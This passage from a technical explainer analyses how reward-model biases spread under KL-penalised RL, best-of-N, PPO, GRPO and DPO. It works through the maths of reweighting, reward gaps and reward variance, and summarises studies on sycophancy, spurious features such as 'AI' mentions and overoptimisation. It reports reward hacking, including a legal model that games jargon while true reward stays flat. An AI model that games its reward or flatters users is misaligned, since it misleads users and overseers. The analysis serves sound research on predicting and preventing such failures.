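The behaviour becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀, and less common if it is smaller. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the reference policy shows the behaviour half the time, and close to zero when it almost always or almost never does. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the reference policy gives the correct answer high probability whatever the user believes, the rate at which it agrees with the user's mistake should therefore change very little.

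The result is easier to use as odds. The new odds of the behaviour are the old odds, p / (1 − p), multiplied by m₁ / m₀. If every response with the behaviour scores exactly kβ higher than every response without it, m₁ / m₀ is eᵏ, which is e for a lead of β, e⁵ for 5β and e¹⁰ for 10β.

| Prevalence in the reference policy | Lead of one β | Lead of five β | Lead of ten β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
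| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 2.2% |

The effect of a reward lead thus depends on how common the behaviour was at the start. A lead of five β takes a behaviour from 1% of responses to a majority, but one that starts at one in a million would still appear only about once in 7,000 responses. It would need a lead of almost 14 β to reach half of all responses. A bias like the one toward triple spaces, which none of the sampled answers contained before editing, might belong in the table's bottom row or below it. A rare behaviour should still not be dismissed when β is small. One developer mentioned earlier settled on β = 0.01, where a reward difference of 0.05 is already a lead of five β.

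Dymetman makes a related point about verifiers, programs that give a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. For the best policy to be correct 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference policy is correct 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is correct half the time. If the reference policy is already correct 90% of the time, no optimisation is needed. Two experiments with the same β but different starting policies are therefore not equally strong tests of a reward. Dymetman suggests choosing the target rate of correct answers first and calculating β from it.

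### When the average reward gap is enough

The averages m₁ and m₀ are less convenient than an ordinary average of scores. When optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large compared with the differences between scores, exp(r / β) is close to 1 + r / β. The theorem then reduces to

change in prevalence ≈ p · (1 − p) · (reward gap) / β

The direction of the change now depends only on the reward gap. In the invented example of bold text, the prevalence was 30% and the reward gap was 0.8. At β = 8, the approximation gives an increase of 2.1 percentage points, which matches the exact answer if scores do not vary within the bold answers or within the plain ones. At β = 1, the approximation gives 16.8 points, while the exact answer is 18.8. At β = 0.1, it gives an impossible 168 points, while the exact formula gives a rise of about 70 points, to 99.9%.

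Shapira and colleagues prove that when optimisation is weak enough (large β), a behaviour becomes more common overall if its covariance with the reward, averaged over prompts, is positive. On each prompt, this covariance is the reward gap multiplied by p(1 − p), so its average can be positive even when the average gap is negative. For example, suppose the policy uses bold half the time on one prompt, with a reward gap of +0.2, and 1% of the time on another, with a gap of −1. The average gap is −0.4, but bold text becomes more common overall because its use on the second prompt can fall by at most one percentage point.

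They also show that if 1 / β increases slightly, the average of g changes in proportion to the covariance of g and r under the best policy for the current β, rather than under the reference policy. A reward gap measured before training is therefore reliable for the first small step away from the reference policy, but may need to be measured again after that. This result compares the best policies for different values of β. It does not describe a single training run, for which other researchers have derived separate equations.

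### When the average gap gives the wrong direction

With stronger optimisation, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose responses without some behaviour always score 0.5, while responses with it score 0 95% of the time and 5 the remaining 5%, averaging 0.25. The reward gap is −0.25, so a developer who looked only at the gap would expect the behaviour to become less common.

This is correct at β = 10, where m₀ is exp(0.05), or 1.051, and m₁ is 0.95 + 0.05 · exp(0.5), or 1.032. The behaviour's prevalence falls from 10% to 9.8%. At β = 0.5, m₀ is e, or 2.7, but m₁ is 0.95 + 0.05 · exp(10), or about 1,100. The odds of the behaviour rise by a factor of about 400, and its prevalence rises from 10% to 98%. The direction of the change reverses at a β of about 3.65.

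This reverses a counterexample by Shapira and colleagues, in which a behaviour spreads under weak optimisation but declines under strong optimisation because a few responses without it score extremely well. In both cases, only β varies, while the reward function and the reference policy stay fixed. A prediction that a behaviour will increase or decrease can therefore be right for one training run and wrong for another that uses the same reward model.

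The high scores are also easy to miss. If a developer sampled 20 responses that show the behaviour, there would be a 36% chance that none scored 5, which would make the behaviour look like a pure disadvantage. Estimating m₁ gets harder as β shrinks, because m₁ depends more and more on responses too rare to appear in a sample. At β = 0.5, nearly all of the trained policy's responses with the behaviour would be high-scoring ones, so the behaviour would also look different from what the developer mostly saw before training. For example, a flattering answer may score 5 because it flatters in an unusual way.

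### Best-of-N

Selecting the best of N responses also reweights the reference policy. Let U(y) be the share of the reference policy's responses to the prompt that score no higher than y. A given response wins if the other N − 1 all score below it, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N samples could be the winner. Assuming that ties never occur, Shapira and colleagues show that

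change in the average of g = N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

This equation describes the procedure exactly, and the procedure requires no training that could fail. The procedure also uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every reward does not change the result, whereas it would under the KL-penalised objective.

Since the weight on a response is at most N, best-of-N can make a behaviour at most N times as common. With N = 100, a behaviour that starts at one in a million can reach at most one in 10,000. Best-of-N is therefore a poor way to look for very rare behaviours that longer training could bring out.

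The effect in the previous example also reverses here as N grows. With a prevalence of 10%, only 0.5% of all responses score 5. If N is 4, the winner usually scores 0.5, and the behaviour's prevalence falls to 2%. If N is 100, at least one sample scores 5 with a probability of 39%, so prevalence rises to 39%. Prevalence passes its original 10% at about N = 21. A developer who tested the reward model only with small values of N would see the behaviour become rarer and might wrongly conclude that PPO would also make it rarer.

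### The policy cliff

A reward function is never known exactly, so it matters whether a small error in the reward leads to only a small error in the predicted policy. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that without a penalty, the error in the policy can be large. The paper treats writing a response as a series of token choices, and studies policies that always choose a token leading to the highest possible total reward. The best policy changes smoothly with the reward if one token is strictly best at every step and remains so when the reward changes a little, but it can jump if two or more tokens tie.

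The proof adds an arbitrarily small amount to the value of one of the tied tokens, then works backwards to find a reward function that produces these new values. This reward function is almost identical to the original, but the favoured token is now the only best choice. A policy that had always chosen another of the tied tokens has to switch completely. A policy that had split its probability evenly among m tied tokens has to move (m − 1) / m of it, which is at least half, to the favoured token, however small the change in reward.

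Suppose a correct answer gets full reward whether it is written as ordinary prose or as JSON, a structured data format. A tiny bonus for JSON then makes JSON the only best choice. Xu suggests that such jumps explain why the style of trained models sometimes changes abruptly. That explanation fits verifiers better than ordinary reward models, because a verifier that scores every correct answer 1 produces many exact ties, while a network that can output many different scores rarely produces any.

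Ties between policies also make prediction difficult, even when the reward is known exactly. Dymetman notes that, without a penalty, all policies that give only correct answers are equally good under a verifier. One such policy always repeats a single correct answer, while another keeps the full variety of the reference policy's correct answers. The reward can't be used to predict which will result, so a feature the verifier ignores, such as bold text, could appear in anywhere from 0% to 100% of answers, within the range that correct answers allow.

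A KL penalty with any weight β above zero removes this ambiguity because it leaves only one best policy. As β approaches zero, that policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its incorrect answers deleted and the remaining answers kept in their original proportions. In this limit, bold text would be exactly as common as it was among the reference policy's correct answers.

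The penalty also makes the optimal policy change continuously as the reward changes. If no response's score changes by more than ε, the reweighting formula implies that no response's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(2ε / β). Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and have equal scores, and give one of them a bonus of 0.01. Its share of their combined probability goes from 50% to 50.25% if β is 1, to 73% if β is 0.01, and to 99.995% if β is 0.001. So when β is small enough, a tiny change in score can still shift the policy almost as abruptly as it would without the penalty.

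Xu proves a similar result for entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for spreading probability over many tokens. When the reward changes, the next-token probabilities move by at most the largest change in reward divided by 2α(1 − γ), where α is the weight of the bonus and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the rewards of later tokens. The movement is measured as total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a bonus for responses that the reference policy was already likely to give. Both kinds of regularisation make the policy more stable but reduce the reward it gets, because it continues to give responses that don't score best.

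### What real training does differently

The reweighting formula allows the probabilities for each prompt to be chosen separately and without restriction. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows this in its proof, which splits the objective into one independent problem per prompt. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes bold text more likely in answers about cooking may also make it more likely in answers about law, however the reward model scores the law answers.

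The network may also be unable to represent the best policy. Dymetman illustrates this with a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The model's last token can depend only on the middle one, so the model cannot reproduce the filtered model. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences whose tokens are all the same. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would give about 49% to the six accepted sequences whose middle token differs from the other two. Other policies the small model could represent were much closer to the filtered model, but the objective did not select them because it rewarded a higher share of accepted sequences above all else. Even a version that could represent the filtered model collapsed when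 β was small, because of the path training took.

That example is artificial, but larger models show signs of the same problem. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a way to stabilise reinforcement learning, measured the KL divergence in both directions during training. The usual penalty is on KL(π ‖ π_ref). The reverse, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is large when the policy has almost stopped giving responses that were common under the reference policy. Raising β greatly reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref) but reduced the reverse much more slowly. This suggests that training can eliminate responses to which the reweighting formula gives a substantial probability. If a behaviour occurs mainly in the responses that remain, it could spread far more than the covariance theorem implies.

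Training also does not necessarily continue until the policy reaches its optimum. Shapira and colleagues, who also tested the predicted direction of change for sycophancy, describe their formulas as an idealised limit and acknowledge that limited model capacity and compute could alter the effects. When developers omit the KL penalty, there is no β to put in the formula, and the amount of change depends on the learning rate and on when they stop training.

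Some methods also discard the size of the rewards. GRPO standardises the scores within each group. When a reward function supplies the comparisons for DPO, training uses only which response scored higher. Hamidieh and colleagues found that policies trained in these ways on a mixture of rewards moved about as far from the reference policy as policies trained on a single reward, regardless of the size of the rewards. A lead of five β in the original scores may then be only weakly related to how strongly training favours a behaviour.

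One limit applies to any policy, however it was trained. If a behaviour's prevalence goes from p to q, Dymetman's formulas imply that the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy must be at least

q · log(q / p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Raising a behaviour from one in a million to half of all responses requires a KL divergence of at least 6.2. But a divergence of only 1 could raise it to about 9.5%, if the policy changed in no other way. A small measured divergence is therefore weak evidence that a rare behaviour is still rare.

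## How does sensitivity to a feature differ from pressure to adopt it?

A reward model's sensitivity to bold text is the change in score from adding bold text to an answer and changing nothing else. Policy training instead uses answers the policy wrote, which differ in many ways at once, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, along with all their features. If a policy's bold answers score well because they are more often correct, training will make bold text more common even if the bolding itself has no effect on the score. The pressure to adopt a feature therefore depends on which other features tend to accompany it in the policy's answers, and it can be strong even when sensitivity is zero or negative.

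### Bold text that earns no reward

Suppose the reference policy uses bold text in half of its answers to a prompt. The bold answers are correct 80% of the time, and the plain ones 40% of the time. The reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and nothing for bold. Adding bold to an answer never changes its score, so the sensitivity is zero. The reward gap is 0.8, because bold answers average 1.6 points and plain answers 0.8.

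At β = 1, the reweighting formula gives each correct answer a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, and each incorrect answer a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.8 × 7.39 + 0.2 = 6.11 for bold answers and 0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 = 3.56 for plain ones. The odds of a bold answer rise by a factor of 6.11 / 3.56, or 1.72, which raises the share of bold answers from 50% to 63%.

A developer who noticed this might subtract 0.5 points from every bold answer. The sensitivity is now −0.5, and an analysis of edited pairs would show that the reward model penalises bold. But the reward gap is still +0.3, and the share of bold answers still rises slightly, to 51%. Keeping it at 50% would take a penalty of about 0.54.

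The result depends on β, and the penalty matters much more when optimisation is strong:

| β | Prevalence of bold with no penalty | Prevalence of bold with a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 51% |
| 1 | 63% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 1.3% |

Without a penalty, bold can never exceed 67%, its share among the reference policy's correct answers, because bold answers have no advantage once nearly every answer is correct. The penalty still has an effect at that point, since it separates correct bold answers from correct plain ones. At any β below about 0.86, it outweighs the link with correctness, and bold declines. Predicting how the policy will change therefore requires looking at sensitivity as well as the reward gap. It is hard to say how soon sensitivity outweighs the link with correctness in practice, because real rewards have more than two levels of quality, and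 a feature that accompanies better answers may keep its advantage for longer.

### What the reward gap contains

Researchers who want to describe a reward model usually treat the reward gap as a bad estimate of sensitivity. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which very negative responses also have more typos. The reward gap between positive and negative responses could then be large because of the typos, even if the reward model ignored sentiment. The paper proposes measuring the average treatment effect instead, which is the causal inference term for sensitivity.

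They also distinguish the feature's effect on responses that already have it from its effect on responses that lack it, and note that these can differ substantially. That distinction allows an exact breakdown of the gap:

reward gap = average effect of the feature on the responses that have it + the difference in score that would remain if those responses lost the feature

In the example with a penalty, the breakdown is 0.3 = −0.5 + 0.8. Methods based on edited pairs try to remove the 0.8, which makes sense when the aim is to describe the reward model. But the policy's rewards include both parts, so a forecast must include both. The direction of the edits may also matter. Wang and colleagues mostly added features to responses that lacked them, so the sensitivities they measured may not equal the effect in this breakdown.

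Even the effect of the feature is difficult to isolate. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a response, whatever the instruction. When they used it to reverse the sentiment of responses and then restore it, the reward model ArmoRM's scores did not return to their original distribution. They therefore compare each rewritten response with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both versions have the corrected typos. This cancels the effect of the unwanted changes if those changes don't depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on the reward simply adds to the feature's own.

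### A word that spread with good answers

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B to write both good answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI" and poor, often harmful answers that did not, so that an irrelevant feature accompanied quality. The resulting policy mentioned "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to prompts containing the phrase "can you" and in 11.8% of its answers to other prompts.

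GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers formed the comparisons for a new reward model. In 41.21% of these comparisons only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance when they picked the best and worst answers. GPT-4.1 was not rewarding the word itself, since it chose the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when given pairs with similar content.

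These comparisons did not separate the effect of quality from that of "AI", and the new reward model learned to reward both. Hahm and colleagues checked this with 1,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4.1-mini wrote to differ only in whether they mentioned "AI". The average reward was 5.84 with "AI" and 5.23 without, and the version with "AI" scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. Training the policy with PPO against this reward model, at a β of 0.001, raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to almost 100%. DPO on the same comparisons had the same effect. Best-of-N raised the share from 20% to 60% at N = 16.

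Here the policy's behavior matches the reward model's sensitivity, so an analysis of the reward model would have given the right warning. Hahm and colleagues then scored the same policy's answers with four existing reward models unrelated to it, including Skywork, in which Wang and colleagues found the bias toward triple spaces. The differences below come from the average scores that Hahm and colleagues report.

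| Reward model | Effect of "AI" in matched pairs | Pairs in which the "AI" version scored higher | Reward gap on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | +0.61 | 76.9% | +8.48 |
| Skywork | −4.52 | 24.2% | +31.1 |
| SARM | −0.03 | 13.8% | +0.09 |
| URM | −1.57 | 12.9% | +6.54 |
| QRM | −0.36 | 30.3% | +1.02 |

The reward models use different scales, so scores can only be compared within each row. In matched pairs, all four external models gave the version that mentioned "AI" a lower score, but among the policy's own answers, they gave higher scores to those that mentioned it. When any of these models selected the best of N answers, the share that mentioned "AI" rose with N. A developer who relied on the matched pairs would have predicted that the share would fall.

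The gaps may be somewhat misleading because they pool answers to different prompts. The policy mentions "AI" more often on some prompts than others, so part of each gap may come from differences between prompts. Best-of-N avoids this problem by comparing only answers to the same prompt. A larger limitation is that Hahm and colleagues did not train a policy against the external models. Training would probably push the policy in the same direction at first, but the bold example suggests that strong optimisation could eventually favour good answers without "AI", if the policy wrote enough of them.

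Further experiments support the explanation. Best-of-16 raised the share of answers with "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2% when those answers were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when the two kinds were about equally good. Hahm and colleagues also trained new reward models that were sensitive to "AI" on the original comparisons, then used them in PPO on two ordinary policies in which "AI" did not accompany quality. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the share of answers with "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Sensitivity alone can therefore spread a feature too, though it did so much less in these runs.

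Hahm and colleagues planted the link between "AI" and quality, and say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such links. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence in *Echo Chamber* that it does. They trained small language models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical datasets, each with a recognisable format, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on format, but the models soon wrote almost all their solutions in one format, usually the one that had been most accurate before reinforcement learning. In a model trained on only one dataset, even the quotation marks in the code became uniform.

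One result from Zhao and colleagues also counts against the reward gap as a predictor. A model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its solutions in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and reinforcement learning moved it to the TinyGSM format. They then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the original training mixture. The new model started with a similar split, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, so the reward gap predicted a move to TinyGSM. Instead, reinforcement learning moved the model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its overall accuracy fell. Reweighting also doesn't easily explain why one format takes over so completely, since it would preserve correct solutions in other formats, although a larger KL coefficient did preserve some of them.

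### Text the policy never writes

Edited pairs can also raise false alarms. In Wang and colleagues' samples from six language models, 5 of the 17 candidate biases had a prevalence of 0.0% before editing. These include triple spaces between words, the closing phrase "Hope this helps!" and a silent version of every suggested TikTok video. Other candidates were already common. For example, 33.1% of the sampled answers to conspiracy theorists praised vigilance as responsible scepticism. Training could easily make that praise more frequent, but a policy may never produce triple spaces and so never be rewarded for them.

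This difference is larger in practice than the reweighting formula implies. Triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41, which is 41β when β = 0.01. With that advantage, the optimal policy would use triple spaces almost always, even if only one answer in a million had them before training. But PPO and GRPO reinforce only responses that the policy samples. A run that samples 500,000 responses would have a 39% chance of including even one with such a rare feature, and one example among so many would have little effect. Even so, Wang and colleagues think such biases are worth finding because "it is hard to predict if or when they arise during optimization".

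A feature that a policy rarely uses before training can still become common, so low initial prevalence does not prove safety. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model on a reward designed to favour surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The model used hardly any of either before training and much more of both afterwards. Over about 15,000 scored responses, this reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while a measure of true reward stayed near zero. A policy that occasionally uses one legal phrase can earn slightly more reward by using two, so training can increase jargon gradually. Triple spaces throughout an answer are harder to reach in small steps, though a policy that sometimes doubles a space might learn to use them.

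### Text the analysis never sampled

As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those analysed beforehand and less like those in the reward model's training data. The second shift is the usual explanation for overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this effect carefully. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of true quality. It labelled comparisons for smaller proxy reward models, and the researchers optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, these formulas described the gain in gold score:

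Best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a describes the early improvement, and b describes how quickly it reverses. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a / (2b). Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so their policies could move further before quality fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed that it still applied at values up to 60,000. The formula forecast the overall loss of quality from optimisation, but it does not identify the behaviours responsible. Gao and colleagues also could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

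They attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training data, and give answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better within that data, so the reward model learns to reward length, and continues to do so after extra length has stopped helping. Someone who tested length on ordinary answers would find that people preferred longer ones and the reward model scored them higher, and would miss the flaw, which appears only in answers longer than any in the test. A case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces overoptimisation to a more obvious feature, apologies, which the reward model had accidentally learned to score highly. DPO omits the reward model, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it shows similar declines when the policy moves far from its reference.

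More data of the same kind may not be enough. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model that cannot match human preferences everywhere will settle for the best fit to the starting policy's responses. A later policy needs a different fit, even if the original data were unlimited. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model at intervals, giving each old comparison a weight of

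π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x) / (π_ref(y₁ | x) · π_ref(y₂ | x))

where π is the current policy. Comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to write then count for more. This required no new labels and produced better policies than standard PPO on summarisation and chatbot tasks. A similar reweighting could update a measured reward gap for a later policy, but a few responses would dominate the average as the policies diverged, and no weight can bring in a response that nobody sampled.

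Collecting new comparisons from the current policy avoids that limit, but it did not fully solve the problem for Hahm and colleagues. By their fifth and final round of training and relabelling, "AI" was spreading much more slowly, but the answers were also improving more slowly.

How far can a policy move before its gains run out? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

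√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the policy's KL divergence from its reference. They tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, though a plain log M did about equally well for the smallest proxy. In its simplest form, the formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. Once K is well above log M, further movement brings no more true reward. Any behaviour that spreads after that point is more likely to reflect the reward model's errors, and an analysis of the reference policy's responses is least likely to cover it. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and reweighted samples, and leave policy training to future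 work.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a feature that the analysis flags but the policy does not adopt, and a false negative is one that spreads in training although the analysis ruled it out or did not cover it. Reversing the bold example gives a false positive. If 40% of bold answers and 80% of plain ones are correct, and bold earns a bonus of 0.5, the prevalence of bold falls from 50% to 49% at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it would rise to 99%, so the same finding can be a false positive for one training run and a true positive for another.

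| Error | Cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The policy almost never writes the feature, as with triple spaces | A count in a large sample from the reference policy, and the probability that this policy gives to the edited responses |
| False positive | The feature accompanies the policy's worse answers | The reward gap on the policy's own responses, and best-of-N at several values of N |
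| False positive | The edit changed something else, such as typos | Rewriting each response twice, and using several editing models |
| False negative | The feature accompanies the policy's better answers, as "AI" did | The reward gap on the policy's own responses, and best-of-N at several values of N |
| False negative | The reward model goes wrong only on responses that the policy reaches later | New measurements and human judgements on the highest-scoring responses and on checkpoints during training |
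| False negative | Nobody thought to test the feature | An open-ended comparison of the policy's high-scoring and low-scoring responses |
| False negative | Training spreads the feature for reasons that the rewards do not explain, as in the reversal that Zhao and colleagues saw | A short training run, repeated with different random seeds |

Most of these checks need the reference policy as well as the reward model. Only the measurements on later checkpoints and the short training run involve training. Features that nobody thought to test are the hardest to catch with little effort. Hahm and colleagues tried a method that does not need a list of features. They sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and checked whether the high-scoring and low-scoring answers formed separate clusters in a language model's internal activity. The check flagged 50 prompts for the policy they had altered and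 2 for an ordinary one, and "can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts. However, fewer than half of the flagged prompts contained that phrase, so a developer would still have to read the answers to find out what, if anything, was wrong.

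## Why does one reward model produce different policies?

Developers often train their own policy with a reward model that someone else made. The reweighting formula implies that the result depends on that policy, because the formula starts from the reference policy's probabilities. But the formula describes the end of an ideal training run, and most runs stop earlier. How close a policy comes to that endpoint in a limited run depends partly on how much the reward model's scores vary across the policy's responses.

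### Reward variance and the speed of training

Razin and colleagues distinguish a reward model's accuracy, which they measure against a true reward that stands for human preferences, from its reward variance, which is the spread of its scores over a policy's own responses to a prompt:

reward variance = E[(r(x, y) − average score for x)²], with y sampled from π(y | x)

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on how far apart they are. If a policy's responses to a prompt all score between 0.500 and 0.501, and the better ones always score higher, accuracy is 100% but variance is almost zero.

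To see why this slows training, consider a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Without a KL penalty, training changes each logit at the rate

π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − average score for x)

If every score is close to the average, the logits barely move. Razin and colleagues prove a more general result for language models, assuming small steps and exact gradients. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Dividing V by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

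The bound applies to the average of any reward function, including one that the policy isn't trained on. A habit's prevalence is such an average, where a response scores 1 if it shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't. Low reward variance therefore limits how quickly any habit can spread, however sensitive the reward model is to it.

To test the effect of variance, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with each of six reward models. They used the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five of the six on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This preserves every ranking, so the sixth was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.111. The other five had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 and correctly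 ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's responses.

True reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the less accurate models raised true reward more than training on ArmoRM's unaltered scores. This advantage was temporary, because gains from inaccurate reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse through overoptimisation.

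The training method was RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other responses to the same prompt but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, which would largely cancel a change that shrinks all the scores for a prompt by the same factor. The artificial reward model might therefore have done much better with GRPO. Multiplying all the scores by a constant is less promising, since it also amplifies the noise from estimating gradients with few samples. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this rescaling did not change the overall pattern.

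Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative partly because one of the six was an artificial model with perfect accuracy and low variance. Variance was a weaker predictor in a second experiment, where the starting policy had learned from the same dataset as the reward models. The five trained reward models had similar variances in that experiment, and the correlation fell to 0.26.

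### The same reward models with different starting policies

The variance of the reward depends on both the reward model and the policy. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to one excellent response and −1 to everything else. The variance is then 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy gives the excellent response. This is 0.84 for a policy that gives it 30% of the time, but only 0.000004 for a policy that gives it one time in a million. A second reward model might give 1 to a different excellent response, which the first policy almost never gives and the second policy gives often. Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that each reward model can train one policy quickly and the other extremely slowly, even when the two policies start with the same true reward.

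They then trained six policies with four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true reward, averaged over three runs. The scales differ between policies, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Starting policy and method | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned (RLOO) | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned (RLOO) | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
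| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (RLOO) | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned (RLOO) | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned (RLOO) | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (RLOO) | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned (GRPO) | 0.101 | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned (GRPO) | 0.274 | 0.281 | 0.290 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (GRPO) | 0.139 | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.140 |

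With RLOO, a different reward model performed best for each of the three smallest policies, although the lead for Pythia-1B was within the variation between runs. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest gain for one version of Llama-3.2-1B and the smallest for the other. However, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B performed best for all three larger policies. The theorem proves that such changes in ranking are possible, and the experiments suggest they happen only sometimes.

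The training method matters too. RM-Tulu-V2-8B's clear lead on the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B disappeared when GRPO replaced RLOO.

High variance isn't enough to make a reward model the most effective. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all six policies, and with RLOO its own score rose the most every time. But it never produced the largest gain in true reward, probably because it was also the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' own responses.

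### Policies that stop at a mediocre answer

A policy can also learn quickly without reaching the highest-scoring responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, analyses a case in which the best response scores 1, a mediocre one scores 0.8, and all others score −1. Suppose the starting policy gives the mediocre response 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. By the rate formula above, the mediocre response's logit at first grows about 90 times as fast as the best one's. Soon the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time, and the average reward is close to 0.8. The best response still scores about 0.2 above average, but its logit hardly moves because the policy now gives it so rarely.

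Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. The reweighting formula, with a β of 0.01, would instead put almost all the probability on the best response. A policy that started with the two responses equally common would be much less likely to get stuck, so the same reward model could produce two policies that behave differently.

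They found a similar effect when they trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO. Each prompt included two formatting constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and the policy received half a point for each constraint it met. When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one. In those cases, giving a point only for meeting both could lead it to learn both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both reward schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including some where half points worked and the stricter reward failed. The experiment compared pairs of constraints rather than different starting policies, so it is only indirect evidence about what would happen if a developer changed the policy.

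Another of their theorems applies to biases toward text that a policy almost never writes. If two reward functions differ only on responses that are sufficiently rare under the starting policy, the policies trained on them stay close together. This holds even with exact gradients, so failing to sample the rare responses isn't the only reason. But the responses must be exponentially rarer for longer training, so the theorem guarantees little about a long run.

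Shang and colleagues also tested whether taking the policy into account improves reward model evaluation. Their modified accuracy measure ignores a ranking error if the reward model scores the worse responses below the policy's current average, since training is unlikely to make those responses more common. They trained four policies with 13 reward models each. The modified measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but it still predicted it poorly, with a rank correlation that stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

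### High benchmark scores and poor PPO results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmark scores with results from both best-of-N and PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would score 25%.

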